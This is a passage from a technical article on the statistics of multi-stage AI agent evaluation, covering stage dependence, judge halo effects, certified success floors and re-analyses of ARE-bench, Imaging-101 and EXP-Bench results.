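The stages are independent within each half. On the easy tasks, 90% of 80% is 72%, so 36 of the 50 pass both stages, and on the hard ones 50% of 40% is 20%, so 10 do. The odds ratio is 1 in both halves. The whole 4-point gap comes from the difference between the halves, because the pass rates at both stages are 20 points above average on easy tasks and 20 points below on hard ones, and 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04.

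The 46% figure is still the right forecast for the same mix of tasks. The split matters more to a developer looking for a weakness that makes several stages fail together, because these results contain no sign of a shared cause of failure other than the difficulty of the tasks.

The analyst has to judge difficulty by something other than the runs in the table, such as the time a human expert needs or the pass rates of other models. If the analyst instead called a task easy whenever the agent had passed at least one of its two stages, there would be 84 easy tasks. Multiplying the two stages' pass rates on those tasks would predict 50 passes at both stages, but the actual number is 46. The stages would look negatively correlated, with a phi coefficient of −0.28, only because of how the analyst sorted the tasks.

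Even with a sound difficulty label, tasks within the "hard" half still differ in difficulty, so some dependence between stages will usually remain after the split. The remaining dependence could come from those differences and doesn't prove that the stages share a cause of failure.

### Running the same task more than once

Repeated runs remove the need to label task difficulty. Two runs by the same model on the same task have the same difficulty, whatever makes the task difficult, so an analyst can compare the design result from one run with the execution result from the other. Any correlation between them must come from the task or from how well the model suits it, because an error in one run can't affect the other.

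Suppose the agent attempts each of the 100 tasks twice. It passes design in the first run and execution in the second on 46 tasks, 4 more than the product of the pass rates predicts. If it passes both stages in the same run on 50 tasks, the additional 4 reflect dependence that arose within runs, perhaps because the agent misread a goal in one attempt but not the other, or because a design error carried over into execution.

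Whether repeated runs are informative depends on how often they differ. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 144 combinations of a damaged workflow and an instruction for repairing it, and ran each combination twice.

| | Second run failed | Second run passed |
|---|---|---|
| First run failed | 49 | 4 |
| First run passed | 6 | 85 |

Overall, 62.5% of the runs succeeded. If every combination had the same chance of success, the two runs would have differed on about 67 combinations, but they differed on 10. The phi coefficient between the two runs is 0.85, so about 85% of the variation in results came from differences between the combinations and 15% from luck in individual runs.

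If two stages of a research task both behaved this way, dependence within runs could add at most about 3.5 percentage points to the share of runs that pass both. An analyst would also have to estimate that increase from the few tasks that some runs pass and others fail. Results might vary more between runs with a larger model or a longer task. In a separate pilot by Xu and colleagues, with 96 runs of the same small model on each of 12 tasks, the model got the right answer every time on two tasks, never on six, and between 54 and 91 times on the other four.

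The share of runs that agree is a poor substitute for the phi coefficient. On 12 tasks that agents had already failed once, two sets of runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had the same best recovery methods in 85% of comparisons. But only 1.4% of the recoveries worked, and the matches came from comparisons in which every method had failed in both sets.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looks for causes of failure by comparing a model's successful and failed runs on the same task. The comparison is fair only if the random choices that distinguish the runs are not systematically related to which runs would have succeeded anyway. As a check, the study compared the first tool the model used in each run and found no detectable difference between successes and failures. Its conclusions apply only where a model succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

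### A logistic model

With several models, many tasks and repeated runs, an analyst can estimate the sources of dependence together. The usual tool is a logistic model, which works with the log odds of passing, log(p / (1 − p)). Log odds are 0 when the chance of passing is 50% and 2.2 when it is 90%. For model m, task t, run r and stage s,

log odds of passing = βₛ + aₘₛ + bₜₛ + cᵣₛ

Here βₛ is the general ease of stage s, aₘₛ is how much better than average model m is at that stage, bₜₛ is how much easier than average task t is there, and cᵣₛ is how much better than usual run r is going at that stage. The a, b and c terms are random effects, each assumed to come from a normal distribution with mean zero.

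*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a model of this type to measure how much benchmark rankings depend on the choice of tasks and scaffold, which is the program that runs a language model as an agent. It assumes that all random effects are independent. To study stages, the analyst has to let the effects of each language model, task and run correlate across stages, which gives three sets of correlations.

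| Effects that correlate across stages | Meaning of a positive correlation | Forecasts that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model effects | Models that are good at design are also good at execution | Those for a model not yet tested |
| Task effects | Tasks with a difficult design are also difficult to execute | Those for one model on many tasks |
| Run effects | When a model repeats a task, the runs that go well at design also go well at execution | All of them, including repeated attempts at one task |

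In the example of 100 tasks, β is 1.10 for design and 0.49 for execution. Easy tasks have effects of +1.10 at design and +0.90 at execution, and hard tasks have effects of −1.10 and −0.90. The task effects at the two stages are therefore perfectly correlated, while the run effects are uncorrelated.

A correlation between run effects could come from a shared cause or from inherited errors. One way to tell them apart is to replace the agent's design with a correct one, whether or not its own design passed, and let the run continue. Errors in the agent's design can then no longer affect execution, so any remaining correlation points to a shared cause. If the correlation disappears, inherited errors are the likelier explanation, though the supplied design might also have removed a shared cause, such as a misreading of the goal.

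To get an end-to-end success rate from the fitted effects, the analyst has to simulate many tasks and runs, multiply the stage probabilities within each simulated run, and then average the products. Averaging the stage probabilities before multiplying them would repeat the error of the multiplicative prediction.

Some of these quantities are hard to estimate. Three models provide only three points for each correlation between model effects. Each run gives only one result per stage, so a large run effect at one stage can't be distinguished from chance. The analyst can therefore estimate from the records how run effects at different stages vary together, but can learn little about their size and has to set it by convention.

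A similar difficulty arises when a model does poorly on one particular task at every stage, perhaps because it lacks knowledge of the subject. If each model attempts each task only once, the analyst cannot distinguish this from a bad run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* leaves the two combined because benchmarks rarely repeat the same combination of task, model and scaffold. With repeated runs, the analyst can add a separate term for each pairing of model and task.

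### Model averages and single models

Leaderboards usually publish one average score per model at each stage. A correlation between those averages mostly reflects the model effects.

The correlation between models' average stage pass rates doesn't show whether the stages are dependent within each model. Suppose three models pass design in 30%, 60% and 90% of runs, and execution in 20%, 50% and 80%. These averages are perfectly correlated, but the stages could still be independent within each model. Multiplying each model's two rates would then give the correct end-to-end rates of 6%, 30% and 72%, but pooling the models' runs would give a phi coefficient of 0.24 between the stages. Now suppose all three models pass design in 60% of runs and execution in 50%. The averages don't vary, so their correlation is undefined, yet each model might pass both stages in 50% of its runs, compared with the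 30% expected under independence.

Wan and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested long chains of subtasks. They estimated single-subtask pass rates separately for each model and each simulated service. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks given one at a time. If the subtasks were independent, it would complete at most 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Differences between models cannot explain that gap, although lenient grading of the chains probably explains part of it.

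Pooling can also hide dependence. Wan and colleagues found a close match for chains of two subtasks, but the individual services had large gaps in both directions, which cancelled out when pooled.

### Stages the agent never reached

If a design fails, the agent may give up or the evaluator may stop the run, so nobody learns how execution would have gone. Suppose 60 of 100 runs pass design and continue, and 45 of those pass execution. If the analyst records the 40 stopped runs as execution failures, the phi coefficient is 0.74 and the odds ratio is infinite, although none of those runs reached execution. If the analyst leaves them out, no runs with a failed design remain for comparison. The chain rule still gives the correct end-to-end rate of 45%, but these records contain no information about dependence. To estimate it, the analyst needs a "not reached" entry alongside pass and fail, and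 some runs that continue after a failure.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, deal with this problem in tests of security agents. Some of their tasks check whether an agent can remember a piece of information and use it many steps later. For each task, they mark the earliest point at which the agent has what it needs to use the ability, then report how often the agent completes the task, how often it reaches that point, and how often it succeeds after reaching it. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing information because in many of its failed runs it had never found the information. When it did find it, it usually completed the task.

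The success rate after that point is conditional, so it covers only a selected set of runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how much scores vary between repeated runs, both for all runs and for only those that made a genuine attempt. It warns that the second figure may be biased because the restriction selects runs by their outcome.

Runs that produce no answer raise the same issue. In one part of their experiment on pairs of agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues got no usable response for 1,365 of 2,000 planned jobs, mostly because the model returned empty text. They treat the remaining 635 jobs as a selected sample, since a model that returns nothing would probably have failed the job too.

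### One judge for every stage

Code can check whether a program runs, but benchmarks often use a language model to judge a design or an analysis. If one judge scores a whole run, a high score at one stage may pull up the scores at the others. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can make stages look correlated when they aren't.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in twelve judge models that scored essays on several traits. The correlations between a judge's scores for different traits were between 0.48 and 0.79, mostly because writers who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. After adjusting for real differences between the essays, the correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The study found no credible evidence that the models were worse than trained human raters. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method of adjustment,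 since estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one method and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

Even a small halo can make independent stages look dependent. If two independent stages have true pass rates of 70% and 60%, and a judge passes both in 5% of runs, fails both in another 5%, and is otherwise correct, the measured phi coefficient is 0.12 instead of 0. Judging errors that are unrelated from stage to stage move the coefficient toward 0. If the judge reversed 10% of the verdicts at random in the example of 100 tasks, the phi coefficient would fall from 0.18 to 0.11.

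One way to keep scoring from adding correlation is to judge each stage without showing the judge the other stages' scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests by giving the judge one criterion at a time. Using several judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled about 1,000 items, and the average phi coefficient between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Code is safer where it can do the scoring. Bhardwaj and colleagues used only code so that scoring could not add correlation.

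### Unequal pass rates

The phi coefficient can reach 1 only if both stages have the same pass rate. Otherwise its maximum is the square root of the ratio of the smaller odds of passing to the larger. If one stage has a pass rate of 95% and another 50%, the odds are 19 and 1, and phi cannot exceed 0.23 even if every run that passes the harder stage also passes the easier one. A low phi between a very easy stage and a hard one is therefore weak evidence that the stages are independent.

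This limit can reverse a ranking. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared pairs of agents that ran different models, made by either the same company or different companies. Phi was 0.75 for the same company and 0.82 for different companies, so changing the company seemed to make the failures more correlated. But the agents in the same-company pair failed 39% and 51% of their jobs, which limits phi to 0.79, while those in the other pair failed 38% and 37%, which limits it to 0.98. The log odds ratio was 4.9 for the same company and 4.7 for different companies, and the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

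The odds ratio doesn't have this limit, because multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant leaves it unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they adopted it as their main measure only after seeing the reversal. If a cell of the table is empty, the odds ratio is zero or infinite, and the usual repair is to add one half to every cell. In another of their comparisons, the log odds ratio was 7.3, the highest in the study, but it depended on that added half because one cell was empty. They advise against comparing this figure with those from agents that fail far more often.

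The odds ratio is usually the better choice for comparing dependence between different pairs of stages. Forecasting requires the share of runs that pass both stages, which also depends on the pass rates.

### Small samples

When two stages are close to independent, the 95% margin of error of the phi coefficient is about 1.96 / √n for n tasks. With 75 tasks, the margin is 0.23, so a measured value of 0.18 could reflect a true value anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.4. For pass rates of 70% and 60%, a margin of 0.23 corresponds to about 5 percentage points in the share of runs that pass both stages. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 385 tasks, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,540.

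Repeated runs are a weak substitute for more tasks. If runs agreed as closely as they did for Xu and colleagues, 150 runs on 75 tasks would provide about as much information on a pass rate as 81 runs on separate tasks. To get a margin of error that accounts for this agreement, the analyst can use a bootstrap, drawing tasks at random from the sample many times and recalculating the result each time. Each draw should keep all of a task's runs and stages together.

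Five stages have ten pairs, so testing each pair at the usual 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if all the stages are independent.

### Failed runs only

People studying why agents fail often collect only the failed runs and note which stages went wrong. This makes independent stages look strongly negatively correlated.

Estimating dependence from failed runs alone can make independent stages look negatively correlated. Suppose a run has two independent stages that each fail 20% of the time. Both fail in 4% of all runs and at least one fails in 36%, so both fail in 4 / 36, or 11%, of the failed runs. Each stage fails in 20 / 36, or 56%, of the failed runs, and multiplying those rates gives an expected 31% in which both fail. The phi coefficient within this sample is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that a failure at one stage protects against a failure at the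 other. The correlation is negative because a failed run that passed one stage must have failed the other.

If a run succeeds exactly when both stages pass, the evaluator can correct the estimate by including the number of successful runs. For example, 100 runs might include 4 that failed at both stages, 16 that failed only at the first, 16 that failed only at the second, and 64 that succeeded. The odds ratio is then (64 × 4) / (16 × 16), which is 1. If runs can succeed despite a flawed stage, the evaluator also has to score each stage of the successful runs.

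The overlap between two stages' failures can't be interpreted without each stage's failure rate over all runs. *The Collaboration Tax* reports that for two of its four stages, 67% of the runs that failed at at least one failed at both. Strong dependence could produce that overlap, but so could two independent stages that each failed in 80% of all runs.

### A floor that assumes no pattern of dependence

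Sometimes evaluators have measured some of the stages together, but not all of them on the same runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a method for finding the lowest end-to-end success rate consistent with such measurements.

A run with three stages has eight possible patterns of passes and failures, and the end-to-end success rate is the probability that all three stages pass. The probabilities of the eight patterns are unknown, but they can't be negative and must add up to 1. They must also match every measured rate. For example, the probabilities of the four patterns in which stage 1 passes must add up to the success rate of stage 1. Linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a sum under constraints like these, then gives the lowest and highest end-to-end rates consistent with the measured rates.

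An analyst can calculate limits on the end-to-end pass rate by hand for the earlier three-stage case, where 60% of runs passed each stage and 46.5% passed each pair of stages. The runs that pass stages 1 and 2 and the runs that pass stages 1 and 3 all fall within the 60% that pass stage 1. These two groups must therefore overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percentage points, so the end-to-end rate is at least 33%. It is at most 46.5%, because a run that passes all three stages also passes any two of them. Without the pair rates, the limits would be 0% and 60%.

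Measured rates are estimates, so the method replaces each with a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true rates at once. The certified floor is the lowest end-to-end rate consistent with the intervals, and it holds for any pattern of dependence between the stages.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the method on 717 jobs. Four copies of the same model did each job separately, and the copies take the place of stages in the calculation.

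| Rates measured | Range if the measured rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy and each pair (10 rates) | 50.8% to 55.7% | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus each group of three (14 rates) | 52.7% to 53.4% | 0.4116 |

All four copies actually succeeded on 53.3% of the jobs. With the rates for groups of three included, the range is less than one percentage point wide, so almost all of the gap between the lower bound and the actual result comes from allowing for sampling error in 14 rates at once.

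An evaluator who has run and scored whole projects doesn't need this method. It is simpler to count the successes and compute one confidence interval for the success rate, and this gives a higher lower bound, about 0.50 for these 717 jobs.

### Why a fitted model can grow surer of a wrong answer

Fitting a model of the dependence is another way to fill in combinations that nobody measured, but the forecast then depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula. In this model, each stage has a hidden score made up of a factor shared by all stages and noise specific to that stage. The run passes a stage if that stage's score is above a threshold.

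In the three-stage case, such a model matches every measured rate exactly and predicts an end-to-end rate of 39.2%. If the true rate is at the lower limit of 33.0%, the prediction is about 6 points too high, and comparing the model with the pass rates and pair rates would not detect the error.

More data makes this worse. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but the 6-point error stays the same, so the confidence interval narrows around 39.2% and eventually excludes the true rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed this by simulating 200 samples of each size and checking how often the model's 95% lower bound was at or below the true rate.

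| Sample size | Bound correct, model wrong | Bound correct, model right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The floor from linear programming was correct in all 1,600 samples.

The same criticism applies to the logistic model above, because it assumes normally distributed random effects. The model is still useful for dividing dependence among models, tasks and runs. But an analyst who uses it to forecast an end-to-end rate should first compare its prediction with the observed share of runs that passed all the stages, which requires some complete runs.

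The distribution-free floor is conservative. A certified floor of 41% for a system that succeeds 53% of the time may be too low to act on. Measuring more combinations raises the floor, but only if the evaluator can score three or more stages on the same runs. Each additional rate also widens all the confidence intervals, so a rate that adds little information could lower the floor. Fixing the full list of 14 rates in advance prevents this, and it would have lowered the floor by only one percentage point when Bhardwaj and colleagues used 10 of them.

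The number of unknowns doubles with every stage. Four stages have 16 patterns and five have 32, which a computer can handle quickly, but fifty stages have about a quadrillion. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest certifying a long chain in pieces and combining the results, but they haven't worked out how much this would lower the floor.

The method also assumes that the runs are independent of each other, though the stages within a run need not be. If the 717 jobs were equivalent to only 478 independent ones, the floor would fall from 0.41 to 0.38. The floor applies only to the task mix and model version that the evaluator tested, so a new model version requires measuring everything again.

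## What published benchmark scores show

Comparing the product of the stage rates with the true success rate requires a success rate for each part of a task and one for the whole task, preferably from the same runs. Few benchmarks of research agents publish both. Two from 2026, ARE-bench and Imaging-101, come close to doing so, and the older EXP-Bench is the source of a claim that agents complete only 0.5% of research experiments. None of the three papers reports a product or a correlation between parts, so the products, correlations, odds ratios and limits given here are computed from their tables.

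### ARE-bench: three requirements for one delivery

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench* from recorded sessions in which researchers used AI agents on their own projects. For each task they chose one request from a session, such as repairing a training script after a failed run, and restored the project's files to their state at that moment, including outdated drafts and the remains of failed attempts. The agent gets the files, the request and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply. To succeed, it has to complete only that step of the project, not a whole study.

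A judge model, GLM-5.3 in most runs, grades each run against a hidden checklist of yes-or-no items, with an average of 15.6 items per task. The items describe outcomes and leave the method open. The judge checks one item at a time, and a run succeeds only if it passes every item. Seven models each attempted every task three times, for 225 runs per model.

Lin, Ren and colleagues also sort the items into completeness, correctness and compliance with constraints, and report, for each kind, how often a run passes every item. A correctness error can arise in the design, the code or the analysis, so these kinds are not stages. The multiplication rule still applies to them, because a run has to pass all three.

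| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Constraints | Product (computed) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 83.1% | 71.1% | 93.8% | 55.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | 62.7% | 89.3% | 49.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 47.1% | 88.9% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 43.6% | 84.9% | 29.3% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80.4% | 39.1% | 81.8% | 25.7% | 30.7% |
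| Kimi-K3 | 76.4% | 34.2% | 83.6% | 21.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.0% | 31.1% | 79.1% | 17.7% | 25.8% |

The overall rate is 5 to 11 percentage points higher than the product for all seven models. Each row covers a single model, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

The number of failed runs with a correctness error gives a sharper result. For GPT-6.1-Sol, 65 of the 76 failed runs had one, so 160 of the 225 runs passed correctness. Of those 160, 149 (93%) were also complete and within the constraints. Across all 225 runs, that share was at most 83%, because only 83% of runs were complete. Among the 65 runs with a correctness error, it was between 37% and 58%. The phi coefficient between passing correctness and meeting both other requirements is therefore between 0.42 and 0.60. The same calculation proves positive dependence for every other model except GLM-5.3-Flash, whose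 published rates are not quite enough to prove it.

Some of this dependence may come from the scoring. The paper doesn't say whether one checklist item can count under two kinds. If it can, a single mistake could count as a failure under both. Even without shared items, the judge fails any item whose evidence is missing, so an agent that leaves out a table of results could fail both a completeness item about the table and a correctness item about its numbers.

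The paper also leaves open whether every task has items of all three kinds. All 21 part rates in the table are multiples of 1/225 before rounding, so all 75 tasks appear to count toward each rate. A task with no constraint items would then automatically pass the constraint part. This would raise the constraint rate, but would make the three kinds look more dependent on each other only if such tasks were also easier in other respects.

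One decision can cause an agent to fail several items, as happened when two agents repaired the same training script. The script trained a model that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene, and the repair had to keep to the method in a research paper. Both agents got the training running again, but one passed all 20 items and the other passed 16. The second agent had replaced a distance measure in one part of the training objective and reused the new expression in another part, which accounts for two of its four failures.

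The gap between the product and the true rate also depends on how finely one divides the task. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 92.7% of a task's items on average. If the items were independent, the chance of passing 15.6 items would be about 31%, but the true rate is 66%. The true rate is therefore 11 points above the product of three parts and 35 points above the product of about sixteen. The 35-point figure is rough because tasks differ in how many items they have. The failures are also more concentrated than independence predicts. About 38% of the model's failed runs missed three or more items, compared with about 15% if the items were independent.

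### ARE-bench: the seven stages

ARE-bench also has a score for each of seven research stages. A run passes a stage if it passes all of the task's items at that stage. A stage's pass rate covers only the tasks that have items at that stage.

| Stage | Tasks | GPT-6.1-Sol | Kimi-K3 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 26 | 88.5% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| Design | 41 | 73.2% | 48.0% | 59.5% |
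| Data and environment | 20 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Code | 32 | 85.4% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Execution | 33 | 76.8% | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Analysis | 34 | 86.3% | 64.7% | 71.1% |
| Writing | 31 | 80.6% | 47.3% | 61.9% |

Design and execution are among the three hardest stages for every model, and the models' average scores at the two stages have a correlation of 0.92. A correlation between averages doesn't show whether a model fails at both stages in the same runs. The correlation between code and writing is lower, at 0.65, largely because Kimi-K3 ranks third at code and last at writing.

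Multiplying GPT-6.1-Sol's seven stage rates gives 27%, far below its overall rate of 66%. Most of that difference is unrelated to dependence between stages, because the average task has items at only 2.9 of the seven. A proper prediction would multiply the rates for only the stages each task involves, then average over the tasks. This can't be done from the published table, which gives the number of tasks at each stage but not which tasks have which stages.

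Those numbers still limit what the prediction could be. The average product is lowest if all the tasks have the same predicted rate, and highest if some tasks combine nearly every stage and most of the others have only one. For GPT-6.1-Sol the limits are 56% and 63%, so its true rate of 66% is too high for independent stages, however the stages are spread over the tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5 the limits are 44% and 56%, and the true rate is 57%. The other five models' true rates lie within their limits, so the table is inconclusive for them. The two strongest models exceed their upper limits by only 3.5 points and 1 point, but the gap between the true rate and the actual product is probably larger, because real tasks are unlikely to match the arrangement that produces the upper limit.

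### Requirements from earlier in a project

Lin, Ren and colleagues also tested how much the success rate depends on requirements that the current request doesn't repeat. They kept the deliveries and verdicts the same and changed only which checklist items counted.

| Model | Request and general professional norms | Adding requirements from earlier work and project files | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
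| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

The three models look equally good when the checklist covers only the request itself and general norms. When it also covers earlier decisions and the contents of the project's files, their success rates fall by 29 to 41 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores well above Kimi-K3.

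These are inherited requirements rather than inherited errors, because the earlier decisions were sound and the agent failed to respect them. Overlooking one such decision is a plausible shared cause of failures in the design, the code and the written report, but the test can't confirm this. Depending on the model, 41% to 58% of the runs that met the request and the general norms also met the requirements from earlier work. Measuring dependence between the two groups of checks would also require that share among the runs that failed the request or the general norms, which the paper doesn't give.

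The test matters more directly for forecasts that multiply scores from several benchmarks. Many benchmarks start the agent in a clean workspace with no earlier decisions to respect, so their scores leave out this source of failure and the product can be too high. PaperBench, for example, tests whether agents can replicate AI papers. The paper notes that Qwen3.8-Max scores 93% on a version of PaperBench that assesses the agent's code without checking that it runs. The same model completed 38% of the ARE-bench tasks.

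### Imaging-101: planning and coding in separate tests

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 57 tasks in computational imaging, which means reconstructing an image from indirect measurements, as in a CT scan or a picture of a black hole. Each task comes from a published paper with working code. The models took three separate tests on every task.

- In the planning test, the model reads a description of the problem and writes a plan. Experts check its preparation of the data, its model of the physics and its choice of reconstruction algorithm, and the plan passes if all three are right.
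- In the function-level test, the model gets a correct reference plan and writes the program's functions one by one. Each function has to reproduce the reference program's numbers, and the model has ten rounds to fix its mistakes. The task passes if every function does.
- In the end-to-end test, the model gets the description and the data, writes the whole program and runs it, with up to five rounds of revision. It succeeds if the final image is close enough to a known reference.

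Chen and colleagues published a table that combines Claude Opus 4.6's results on the three tests. The numbers in brackets are for the tasks that the model also completed end to end.

| | Plan right | Plan wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions right | 7 (5) | 6 (1) | 13 (6) |
| Some function wrong | 22 (8) | 22 (3) | 44 (11) |
| Total | 29 (13) | 28 (4) | 57 (17) |

Success at planning was almost unrelated to success at the function level. The plan was right on 50.9% of tasks and the functions on 22.8%, so both would be right on 11.6% if the two were independent. Both were right on 12.3%, and the phi coefficient is 0.03. The odds ratio is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.0, so with only 57 tasks a moderate dependence in either direction remains possible.

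The model nevertheless completed 29.8% of the tasks end to end, more than twice the product. Dependence alone can't produce this result, because if a task could succeed only when both the plan and the functions were right, the success rate could not exceed the lower of the two rates, 22.8%. Of the 17 successes, 12 were on tasks where the model had failed the planning test, the function-level test or both.

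A model can succeed on the whole task without passing the other two tests, partly because the end-to-end test is more lenient. It measures only the quality of the final image, while some function tests require agreement to about ten significant digits. A simpler method can also be good enough for the test data. On a task that involved a video of a black hole, the model's plan left out a recommended assumption about how the image moves between frames, but the image in the test data changed too slowly for this to matter.

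The model can also repair its program when something visibly goes wrong. On one CT task its functions failed their tests, but it used the mismatched array sizes and large errors from the end-to-end test to produce a working program by the fifth round. Mistakes that cause no crash, such as a missing scaling factor, are much harder for the model to find.

### What separate tests leave out

The three tests are separate attempts, which removes most of the reasons that stages of a single run might fail together. If the model misreads a task or makes other errors while planning, these don't affect the function-level test, which is a new attempt with a correct reference plan. The reference plan may also contain knowledge that the model lacked. In a task on imaging objects around a corner, none of the seven models' plans included both steps needed to convert the sensor readings into the quantity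 that the algorithm expects. In the function-level test, a model only has to implement the steps in the reference plan.

The phi coefficient of 0.03 therefore mostly measures whether tasks that are hard to plan are also hard to code from a good plan, and for Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks they apparently weren't. The coefficient is not evidence that planning and coding are independent when the model has to code from its own plan.

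A model can make very consistent mistakes across attempts. On an MRI task, Claude Opus 4.6 made the same kind of error in 47 of 50 runs, so a failure in one run almost guarantees a failure in the next. Comparing separate tests would detect this weakness unless the inputs had removed it.

The model completed 45% of the end-to-end tasks where its plan was right and 14% of those where its plan was wrong. For the function-level test, the figures were 46% and 25%. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting the plan right matters more for the final result than getting every function right. But the end-to-end test did not use the plan from the planning test, so the figures show only that the model was more likely to finish tasks it could plan correctly, possibly because those tasks are easier. The odds ratio for end-to-end success is 4.9 for the plan (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 18) and 2.6 for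 the functions (0.7 to 9), so 57 tasks are too few to tell which is more closely related to success.

All seven models have a higher end-to-end rate than the product.

| Model | Plan right | All functions right | Product (computed) | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.9% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 22.8% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
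| GLM-5 | 38.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.1% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.6% | 12.3% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% |

GLM-5 got every function right on one task and completed seven end to end. In cases like this, the function-level score is a poor estimate of the chance of writing a working program, and multiplying it by other success rates gives a forecast that is much too low. The agent's tools also matter. Claude Code, which can install packages and work freely on a computer, completed 56% of the same tasks.

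A fairer comparison stays within a single test, in which a plan passes only if all three of its parts do. Assuming the parts fail independently, each model's pass rates on them predict a total of 184 correct plans among the 399 that the seven models wrote. The actual number was 188. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate is 52.7% and the actual rate is 52.6%. The three parts belong to one document written in one attempt, so a misreading of the task could have spoiled them all, but this seems to have happened rarely.

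The same calculation for the three groups of functions predicts that the model would get every function right on 45 tasks, and it did so on 56. This is a modest positive dependence. Errors carried over from one group to another are an unlikely cause, because the model worked from a correct plan and the tests supplied correct inputs for each function. Some tasks are probably harder than others in all three groups, for instance because they need a specialised software library that the model doesn't know well.

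### EXP-Bench and the 0.5% figure

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks taken from 51 AI papers. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and must design the experiment, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion. A judge model scores the design, implementation and conclusion against the original paper, and a separate program checks whether the code runs. The results are mostly of historical interest, because the agents had about 40 minutes per task and used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best.

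The paper reports how often an implementation was both suitable for the task and able to run. This rate can be compared with the product of the two separate scores.

| Agent and model | Implementation | Execution | Product (computed) | Both | Tasks executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0% | 33.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% | 235 |
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 20.3% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 420 |
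| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.2% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 237 |
| OpenHands, Amazon Nova Pro | 19.5% | 26.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 56 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 10.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 140 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 111 |
| IterativeAgent, Amazon Nova Pro | 10.0% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 215 |

The joint rate is clearly above the product for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about equal to it for two other agents, and below it for the rest. With Nova Pro in OpenHands, 15 of 56 programs ran and none of them was a suitable implementation. Negative dependence is possible because a program that does very little has few opportunities to crash. Kon and colleagues note that even mock implementations can run successfully.

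The more serious problem is that the implementation score is the average share of required components that the agent's code contained, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that 35% of the implementations were complete. The joint rate, however, counts tasks, so the gap between it and the product can't be interpreted as dependence.

The scores also seem to cover different sets of tasks. In reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got everything right on 2.0% of tasks, but got everything right with code that also ran on 3.0%. The stricter standard can't have a higher success rate on the same tasks. Each percentage probably reflects a single success, out of about 51 tasks for the 2.0% and 33 for the 3.0%.

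The 0.5% figure has similar weaknesses. It is the share of tasks on which the best agent, OpenHands with o3-mini, got the design, implementation and conclusion right and also produced code that ran. The abstract contrasts it with scores of 20% to 35% on individual parts. But 0.5% is about two tasks out of 420, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06% to 1.7%. The runner-up's 0.4% is one task out of 235.

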